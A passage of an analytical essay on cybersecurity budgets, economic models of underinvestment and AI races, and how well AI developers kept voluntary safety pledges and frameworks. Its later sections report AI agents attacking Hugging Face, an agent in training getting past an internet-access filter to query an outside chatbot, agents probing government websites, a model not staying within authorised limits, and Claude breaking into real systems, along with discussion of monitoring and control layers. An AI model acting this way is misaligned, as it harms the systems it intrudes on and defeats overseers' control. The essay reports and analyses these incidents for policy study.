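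Both findings can be true because the surveys had different respondents and measured different things. IANS reports actual budget changes, while PwC reports expected ones. PwC's sample is global, and more than a third of it comes from companies with revenues of at least $5 billion. PwC also counts any rise as an increase, whether it is 1% or 30%.

Expectations may also be too optimistic. A year earlier, 78% of PwC's respondents had expected an increase, but IANS's latest figures imply that only 45% of American security chiefs got one. The two groups are too different for this to prove anything, but it is a reason not to assume that the 84% have already increased their spending. PwC also finished its survey in July, so the results can't reflect any response to August's open letter.

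The choice of average matters too. If more than half of companies have no growth, the median is zero or below, however much the rest add. The mean does reflect those increases. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that IANS found overall spending rose by 5%, compared with 4% in the previous year's report. *Cybersecurity Budget Growth Hits Five-Year Low, Hiring Slows* (Turner) puts the 2024 increase at 8%. By this measure, budgets were growing more slowly in 2026 than two years before, even though attacks had become much cheaper.

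Smaller surveys show the same pattern. The consultancy BCG found that more than 80% of about 300 security leaders were continuing to raise budgets into 2027, while ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* put the average increase for 2026 at 5%. In ISG's study, 58% of respondents called their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks, although people who run a department often think it needs more money. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports a sharper change among surveyed retail and hospitality companies, whose security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue during 2025.

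Ownership also seems to matter. IANS found that 71% of venture-backed companies had increased their security budgets, compared with 52% of publicly listed ones.

### Does the money buy safety?

Industry surveys are weak evidence that spending more on security makes companies more resilient. PwC's *2025 Global Digital Trust Insights* reported that companies with mature security programmes and fast-growing budgets were also more resilient. But these tended to be large companies that were growing quickly and had many other advantages. The companies described their own performance, and PwC sells security advice. PwC's newer survey gives some reason for doubt, because the share of respondents that had fully put in place all the data protection measures on its list fell from 7% to 5%, while most expected bigger budgets.

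A better test would compare break-ins or insurance claims at similar organisations with and without a particular safeguard. Claims record losses, so they depend less on a security chief's opinion of the department. But organisations that adopt one good safeguard have often adopted several others, which makes it hard to tell which one caused any difference.

Records of how attackers get in offer some guidance on where to spend. Among large organisations in the NCSC's annual review, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*: attackers exploited applications open to the public, tricked staff with fake messages, misused valid accounts or came in through remote-access services. Closing these routes should matter more than guarding against exotic attacks. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks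 this would prevent, because some attackers would try another way in.

AISI's and Irregular's tests are indirect evidence that strong security works, at least for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and Astra failed against the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. Yet Astra solved Zero Energy less than eight months after AISI reported the first complete attack on its weakly defended range. Hardening raises the skill an attacker needs, and frontier models have been acquiring that skill quickly. Human defenders who notice an intruder and respond might add much more protection, but Zero Energy had no human defenders, so tests on it didn't measure how much.

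All this supports particular safeguards better than it supports larger budgets in general.

### Objections to spending more

A common objection is that organisations need better habits more than money. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, blames years of neglected technology and missing basic protections for the weaknesses that AI now exposes. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organisations to take unneeded systems off the internet, repair flaws within hours, protect administrator accounts and practise their response to an attack. He acknowledged that none of this was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

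But basic protections cost money too. To repair flaws within hours, an organisation needs people on call, and it has to replace machines that can no longer take updates. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

The objection is stronger when applied to what companies buy. In the IANS survey, 69% of security chiefs named AI as a priority for new spending, and software's share of security budgets rose from 29% to 35% in a year. IANS researchers described security teams flooded with new tools as vendors try to profit from excitement about AI. A company that buys an AI threat detector but leaves an old, unpatched server exposed to the internet has probably spent its money badly.

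Small utilities and hospitals can't afford to spend more. IANS puts a typical security budget at about $1 million a year for companies with revenues of $100 million or less, and many local water systems are far smaller than those companies. They also can't always follow the standard advice, because a plant may depend on an old controller that nobody can update or take out of service. CSIS therefore wants Congress to fund security work at utilities, small businesses and open-source projects.

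I think this is where extra spending matters most for catastrophic risk.

A security failure at a retailer mostly leads to fraud and stolen data, whereas one at a water plant or hospital can kill people. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states. Access to models may not be what defenders lack most, since a successful attack on Zero Energy cost only $168 in computing. A vetted utility that could test its own network for a similar sum would still need people to make the repairs, so public grants for staff and equipment might achieve more than free access to AI.

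Many signatories of the August letter would profit from the spending they recommend. But AISI and the NCSC, which sell neither security products nor AI, also urge organisations to invest now. Their support is good independent evidence for the general advice, though it doesn't show that any particular product is worth buying. Most of the steps on the NCSC's list don't require AI.

Defensive security can do little to prevent biological misuse, and the people who build and release models control most of the relevant safeguards. They can, for example, remove dangerous material from a model's training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that users might undo it with further training.

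## Would companies spend enough on security if left alone?

A company that improves its security pays the whole cost but often gets only part of the benefit. Tighter containment of OpenAI's agents, for example, would have cost OpenAI money and spared Hugging Face an intrusion. Economists call such a harm an externality, meaning a cost of a company's decision that falls on others. Externalities are the main economic reason to expect companies to underspend on security when no law compels them to spend more.

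### What a firm would choose for itself

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should pay to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability v and costs the firm L. (Strictly, L is the loss multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The examples below assume that someone does.) If the firm spends z, the probability of a breach falls to S(z, v), which economists call the breach function. The firm wants the smallest possible total of expected loss and spending:

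S(z, v) × L + z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. If S′ is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar, which is a negative number, the condition is:

−S′(z, v) × L = 1

If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

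Getting an actual budget out of this requires a formula for S. One that Gordon and Loeb studied is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The condition then becomes vαL/(αz + 1)² = 1, which gives:

z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

Suppose that v is 0.5, L is $10 million and α is 0.00001 per dollar, so that the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach. Then vαL is 50, its square root is about 7.07, and the firm spends about $610,000. The breach probability falls from 50% to about 7.1%, and the expected loss from $5 million to about $710,000. The firm spends no more because any further spending would exceed the resulting reduction in expected loss.

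This firm spends about 12% of what it would otherwise expect to lose, and with this formula the share can never exceed 25%. For the two broader families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best spending is never more than vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. The 37% comes from the second family, in which each dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion. In that family the best share is ln(y)/y, where y = αvL × ln(1/v), and ln(y)/y is at most 1/e.

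The 37% limit does not always hold. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, looked at threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough. Some functions relating spending to the chance of a breach come near this case and meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, yet the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. When Willemson dropped one technical condition about smoothness, the best spending rose to almost 100%. However, *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites proofs by the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov that extend the limit to many more functions.

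Two of the model's assumptions also matter for frontier developers. Gordon and Loeb assume that new security has no fixed costs, but a developer aiming for RAND's highest security level has to put up a shielded building before it gets any benefit. They also hold the attacker's behaviour constant, whereas *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who, like the defender, weighs costs and gains. With such an attacker, Gordon and Loeb's formula gives too low a figure for a wide range of starting vulnerabilities, and a defender may sensibly spend as much as the entire potential loss. A firm that treats 37% as a ceiling could therefore spend too little even to serve its own interests.

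### Adding everyone else's losses

Now suppose the same breach does $100 million of harm, $10 million to the firm and $90 million to its customers and other outsiders. The same formula, with L set at $100 million, gives the best level of spending for everyone.

| | Firm counts only its own loss | All losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $10 million | $100 million |
| Best spending | $0.61 million | $2.14 million |
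| Breach probability | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Expected harm to everyone | $7.07 million | $2.24 million |
| Expected harm plus spending | $7.68 million | $4.37 million |

The extra $1.53 million of spending would prevent about $4.83 million of expected harm. But the firm would receive only a tenth of that benefit, about $0.48 million, so the spending would leave it about $1 million worse off. Its managers could understand the risk perfectly and still decline to spend the money, so better information alone would not fix the underspending.

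For any function that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions, the best level of spending rises with the loss, as long as some spending is worthwhile. A firm that ignores part of the loss will therefore spend less than is best for society, though how much less depends on the function.

AI could make the gap wider or narrower. If better attackers made each dollar of security spending a hundredth as effective, the firm in the example would do best to spend nothing, although the amount best for everyone would rise to about $12.4 million. If AI tools instead made each dollar ten times as effective, the gap would shrink from $1.53 million to about $0.48 million.

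A firm may also have good financial reasons to leave its weakest systems unprotected. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, a very vulnerable system is extremely expensive to protect. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, security spending pays only if the starting vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. If outsiders' losses raised the total to $4 million, spending would be worthwhile up to a vulnerability of about 97%. An old controller at a water plant could easily fall between 70% and 97%, where protecting it would be worthwhile only if the town's losses were counted along with the utility's.

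### When each firm's safety depends on its neighbours

The harm discussed so far goes from the firm to outsiders. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied firms that can harm one another. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 reached the plane this way, in a bag that began its journey in Malta. Computer networks have a similar weakness, since an intruder who takes over one machine can often reach the others.

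Take two identical firms. An unprotected firm has a probability of 0.1 of suffering a direct loss of 100, and a probability of 0.3 of passing a loss of 100 to the other firm. Protection costs 8 and removes the direct risk, but it does nothing against trouble that arrives from the neighbour. A second loss adds no further damage to the first. The expected costs are:

| | Firm B protects | Firm B does not protect |
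|---|---|---|
| Firm A protects | A pays 8, B pays 8 | A pays 38, B pays 10 |
| Firm A does not protect | A pays 10, B pays 38 | A pays 37, B pays 37 |

The 37 is 10 for the direct risk plus 27 for the risk from the neighbour. The 27 is 30 multiplied by 0.9, the probability that the firm has not already suffered a direct loss. The 38 is the protection cost of 8 plus the full 30.

If B protects, protecting costs A 8 and not protecting costs it 10, so A protects. If B doesn't protect, protecting costs A 38 and not protecting costs it 37, so A doesn't protect either. B faces the same costs. "Both protect" and "neither protects" are therefore both stable, because neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Two well-run firms could remain stuck paying 37 each when they could be paying 8.

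A fine of anything over 1 for being unprotected can move both firms to the better outcome, because it makes protection the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Once both firms protect themselves, neither pays the fine. A law that bound only firm A would also work, since B would then save 2 by protecting itself too, and so would a credible agreement. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could have required members to screen bags, and that members could have refused transfers from airlines that did not. Banks could likewise refuse to connect to suppliers that fail a security check.

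When firms differ, a change in security spending by a few of them may be enough to make the rest follow. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when this happens.

The outcome is less encouraging if protection costs 12. Both firms would still be far better off if both were protected, with total costs of 12 each instead of 37. But each could then save 2 by dropping its protection while the other kept paying, so an agreement to invest in protection would collapse unless someone enforced it. This is the prisoner's dilemma that AI developers say they face. A law that bound only one firm would leave that firm with costs of 42 and the other with costs of 10. The case for penalties, and for covering every competitor, is therefore much stronger if developers do face this dilemma than if they merely lack confidence in one another.

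The example also depends on a high risk of spillover. Kunreuther and Heal expect a machine in a computer network to be no more likely to pass on a virus than to catch one. If the spillover probability were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a firm would gain by protecting itself at any cost below 9, whatever its neighbour did, so the trap would disappear at a cost of 8. But with three unprotected neighbours instead of one, the limit falls to about 7.3 and the trap returns. The limit approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows. Real companies can reduce this risk by separating their most important systems from the rest of the network, which the model does not allow.

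### Racing to be first

A frontier developer that skimps on safety saves time as well as money, and the time may be worth more. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

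The race also depends on two numbers, μ and e. Each team's capability is random and lies between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses:

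s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both at 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. With five teams, halving the enmity e or doubling μ reduces the chance to 60%. No team wants a disaster, but each can improve its own position by cutting safety a little, and because they all do this, none gets ahead.

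In the model, the danger falls when there are fewer teams, when they trust each other more, and when research methods reward skill more than haste. Making it less bad to lose the race might also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies how a promise to share out extraordinary profits would affect such a race. A firm that would receive part of its rival's winnings has less reason to take risks to beat that rival.

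Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and is also 67% if each learns the other's. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. This seems to count against the outside evaluators Amodei wants, at least if they reveal how advanced each company's models are.

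But teams in this model choose their safety level only once, whereas real developers can watch each other for years and speed up if they see a rival break an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. That setting is closer to the one Amodei describes, so on balance the theory supports letting outsiders check on developers.

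Firms in such models can also restrain themselves without a law. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. Restraint is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, when safety research is faster, and when firms care more about the future or take any of society's losses into account. But both firms may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI itself.

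It may also be impossible to win the AI race. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the objection that capabilities will keep improving, with no point at which any company or country has won. If several developers can share the market for years, a developer loses less by coming second and is under less pressure to cut corners. This depends largely on whether AI that helps to build better AI turns a short lead into a permanent one. Developers who believe it will may race as if they could win, even if they are wrong.

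An opinion piece in Financial Express argues that a rule that applies to all companies slows rivals too, so safety stops being a competitive disadvantage. This holds only among companies the rule covers, and a developer in a country without it could carry on at full speed.

### How far to trust the models

Nobody has measured the breach functions, and Willemson sees no reason to assume that any function in Gordon and Loeb's two families matches a real security problem. If α in the worked example were 0.000001 instead of 0.00001, the amount that is best for the firm to spend would double to about $1.24 million, and the amount that is best for everyone would nearly triple to about $6.07 million. A regulator could not tell from the outside which value was right, and the firm might not know either. The formula therefore gives a reason to expect a gap between the two amounts, but nobody can use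 it to set a security budget for OpenAI or a hospital.

The reasoning is weakest for rare catastrophes, where the stakes are highest, and Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude them. The firm in their model treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million, which they consider unrealistic when the potential loss is immense. A decision-maker who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would spend more than their formula recommends.

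Expected losses are also very hard to estimate for events that have never happened. A disaster that would cost $1 trillion has an expected cost of $1 billion a year if its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, and $10 million if it is 1 in 100,000. Analysts could not use past accidents to tell which probability is right, so they could honestly defend either figure. A firm's own calculation is distorted further because the firm cannot lose more than it owns, however much harm it does.

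Concern for their reputation could lead firms to take some precautions without regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which firms share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that a firm skipped precautions and refuse its products. If skipping precautions doubles a firm's speed, its market share against one careful rival rises from a half to two-thirds. Ignoring the money saved on precautions, the firm then gains from skipping them only if the chance of being found out is below 25%. Audits and incident reports could raise that chance, but outsiders currently have few reliable ways to check developers' claims.

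Customer demand may also give some companies a stronger reason to invest in safety than others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of the safety it provides. Frontier developers resemble the supplier in this respect, which suggests that the market is least reliable for the companies that develop the most dangerous capabilities. Tsoy's examples are problems such as toxic output and misinformation, which customers encounter often enough to complain about, whereas they have no such experience of a catastrophe to guide what they buy.

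Firms can also spend too much from society's point of view. A bank with visibly strong defences may just divert criminals to another bank. Its security is then worth more to the bank than to the public, which reverses the usual externality. Such overspending is more likely when the threat is a thief choosing between similar targets than when it is a virus that spreads to any machine it can reach. The problem hardly applies to containing a developer's own agents.

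Even where firms clearly spend too little, a law may not correct it. If compliance raised the cost of protection in the two-firm example from 8 to 40, both firms would be worse off protected than they were unprotected at 37. A law could also force the firm in the worked example to spend the full $2.14 million without making anyone safer, if the extra money went to paperwork. The benefit in both examples comes from a lower probability of harm, so a law has to require measures that reduce that probability.

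## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

In theory, companies in a race could still restrain themselves through a credible agreement or out of concern for their reputation. AI developers have been making public safety promises since 2023. They have kept many of the easy and popular ones, but several developers have weakened their promise to stop if their safeguards fell behind, which could have set them back the most.

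### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force.

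The White House's three-page text included no way to tell whether a company had kept its word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore turned it into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They gave the same answer in about 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

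On average, companies satisfied 53% of the questions. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and no company got full marks. The average for this commitment is given as 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The individual scores fit the lower figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three questions on weights, and the only two others that scored any points can have satisfied only one each.

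A zero here doesn't prove that a company's security was bad. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did it, and publishing too much detail could help a thief. Some of the 16 hardly develop models at all. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either.

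It is harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 reported what their models can do, but this also helps them advertise their products. The seven original signatories scored 69% on average, against 45% for those that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* also suggests that companies may have had other reasons for the steps they took. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 whether they would keep their commitments, and only a handful commented publicly.

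### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their rules for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published such rules, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not.

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them even during development. Eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development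 altogether.

These tests have produced some unwelcome results, which suggests they are more than a formality. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a model having crossed a threshold.

But the frameworks' wording usually leaves companies a great deal of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all become less careful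 together without breaking their own rules.

Companies could have made better promises, since one that adopted the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 54%, three times the median. But Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies wrote, and a company with vague rules might still behave well.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using public material and a company survey. The companies did worst on plans to keep very powerful AI under control, where the highest grade was D+.

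| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Published evidence on the 2023 commitments | Wording of safety frameworks | Safety practices in general |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Questions or criteria | 30 | 65 | 37 |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | Anthropic, C+ |
| Median | 50% | 18% | D− |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | Mistral, F |

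The Future of Life Institute's grades are rough. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, which favours companies that publish a lot. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and its aftermath.

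The Future of Life Institute is also not a neutral party. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists, among the institute's announcements, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation that it launched in early 2026. Still, Anthropic came first or second in all three assessments, which used different methods, so its lead over most of its rivals is probably real.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

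Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

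In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic also said the old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, a reason Williams and Freund discuss in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If a test result can halt a company's main business, its staff have a motive to call the result inconclusive.

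The argument from competition is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it is a fair objection to pausing alone. But it was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The main difference by 2026 was that models were much closer to the abilities that might have required a pause, so Anthropic was more likely to have to act on the promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the change at Anthropic, responds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. The earlier text warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the piece claims that Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. This is one person's recollection, but it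 fits Karnofsky's concession.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. The charge that Anthropic broke its commitments is reasonable if it means that the company let people rely on a promise and then withdrew it, but too strong if it means that the company violated the written policy, since the policy allowed for changes.

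The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that this voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

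Companies sometimes keep to a limit even when it costs them money. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Anthropic's willingness to lose business suggests its refusal was sincere, but the refusal may have done little to change what the military can do with AI.

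### How often developers weaken their rules

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks, in twelve pairs. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. That percentage excludes 173 commitments that the companies added. Counting those as changes too lowers it to 48%.

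Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would learn of each change. For 64% of the changes, that reader would have missed which commitment had changed, how it had changed, or both. On a more lenient test that counts vague mentions, the share was 30%. Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. On the stricter test, readers would have missed 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones.

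Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example, used to refer to a substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, compared with the rate of progress in 2020–2024. DeepMind said in announcing the new version that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but the new threshold dropped the doubling and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". This makes it much harder to prove that a model has crossed the threshold.

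These figures warrant some caution. Zhu used versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and some of the documents were Anthropic's own. No second person coded the documents independently. Zhu also counted a minor wording change the same as the loss of a pause pledge. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose, since the people who write announcements may just be more eager to discuss what is new.

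A picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds for caution, "only to move the goalposts" as competition grew. The caption gives no source. The claim that nine companies set thresholds is right if it refers to the 12 developers with published frameworks, because METR found capability thresholds in nine of them.

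The second half of that claim is overstated. Only six of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) had published a second labelled version of their frameworks by the time of Zhu's study; Amazon, G42 and Magic had not. A company can replace a file without relabelling it, but Zhu found only two cases in which this changed anything important. New versions aren't always weaker, either. Meta's 2026 revision strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened 11.

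Zhu found that most changes were for the worse in nine of the twelve pairs of versions, but four of the pairs came from xAI, so this is not a count of companies. It is safer to say that four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers held back several times in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

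A broader pause followed in September. An agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Either way, an incident prompted the pause. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

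OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is better evidence of restraint than a pause after an attack, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model reached the public.

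In one case, a safety framework seems to have worked as intended. In early August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The Hugging Face attack had happened only weeks earlier, so it is hard to know whether the framework would have led to the pause without the attack.

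After Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into real systems, it stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It later decided to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. That decision was less directly tied to an incident and matched what Amodei had been arguing for, so it is the best candidate for a case where the company held back out of conviction.

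Companies may also have acted partly out of fear of the law, as Sacks suspects, and OpenAI faced growing political pressure when it paused in September. But the same incidents that could bring lawsuits also gave companies good reasons to worry about safety, so the timing is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up valuable time in each of these pauses, but they decided for themselves when to start again. The August pause lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several weeks. It is less clear how long the September pause held back OpenAI's research. By 1 December the UK AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the one OpenAI shelved, so OpenAI had either resumed training within about two months or trained much of the new model before it stopped.

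In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, the outsiders with lasting access that Amodei had proposed. These evaluators could make such decisions easier to check. One working inside OpenAI in May and June might have seen the warnings that the company missed before the Hugging Face attack.

This depends on what the evaluators can see and publish, and on whether a company can remove them after a bad report. Since the pledges are voluntary, a company could also narrow the evaluators' access later, as companies have narrowed their safety frameworks.

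### The June order and the White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. In June 2026, apparently because of cybersecurity risks, the president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Such tests can give officials early warning of a dangerous ability. But developers can decline to take part, whereas a pre-deployment approval rule would bar them from releasing a model until an authority had cleared it.

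On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
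2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Checks like these might have helped in the summer. An auditor without advanced knowledge of AI could have asked which monitors were switched on and found that OpenAI was not running its own during the tests that led to the attack.

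The accord is also more specific than the 2023 commitments in some ways, since it sets up particular teams with particular jobs. However, none of the four layers requires a company to stop training or withhold a model if its controls fail. The company only has to make sure someone fixes the problem, with no deadline, which is less than developers once promised in writing.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law in future, and say they will carry them out regardless, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They do face political pressure to comply, since a company that ignored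 the accord would embarrass the president who signed it. But that pressure depends on how much the White House cares about compliance from month to month.

Officials and companies met on 3 December to agree on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is a softer promise than the others. Outsiders will soon be able to see whether companies met these deadlines, although a company could hire an auditor on time and give it very little to do.

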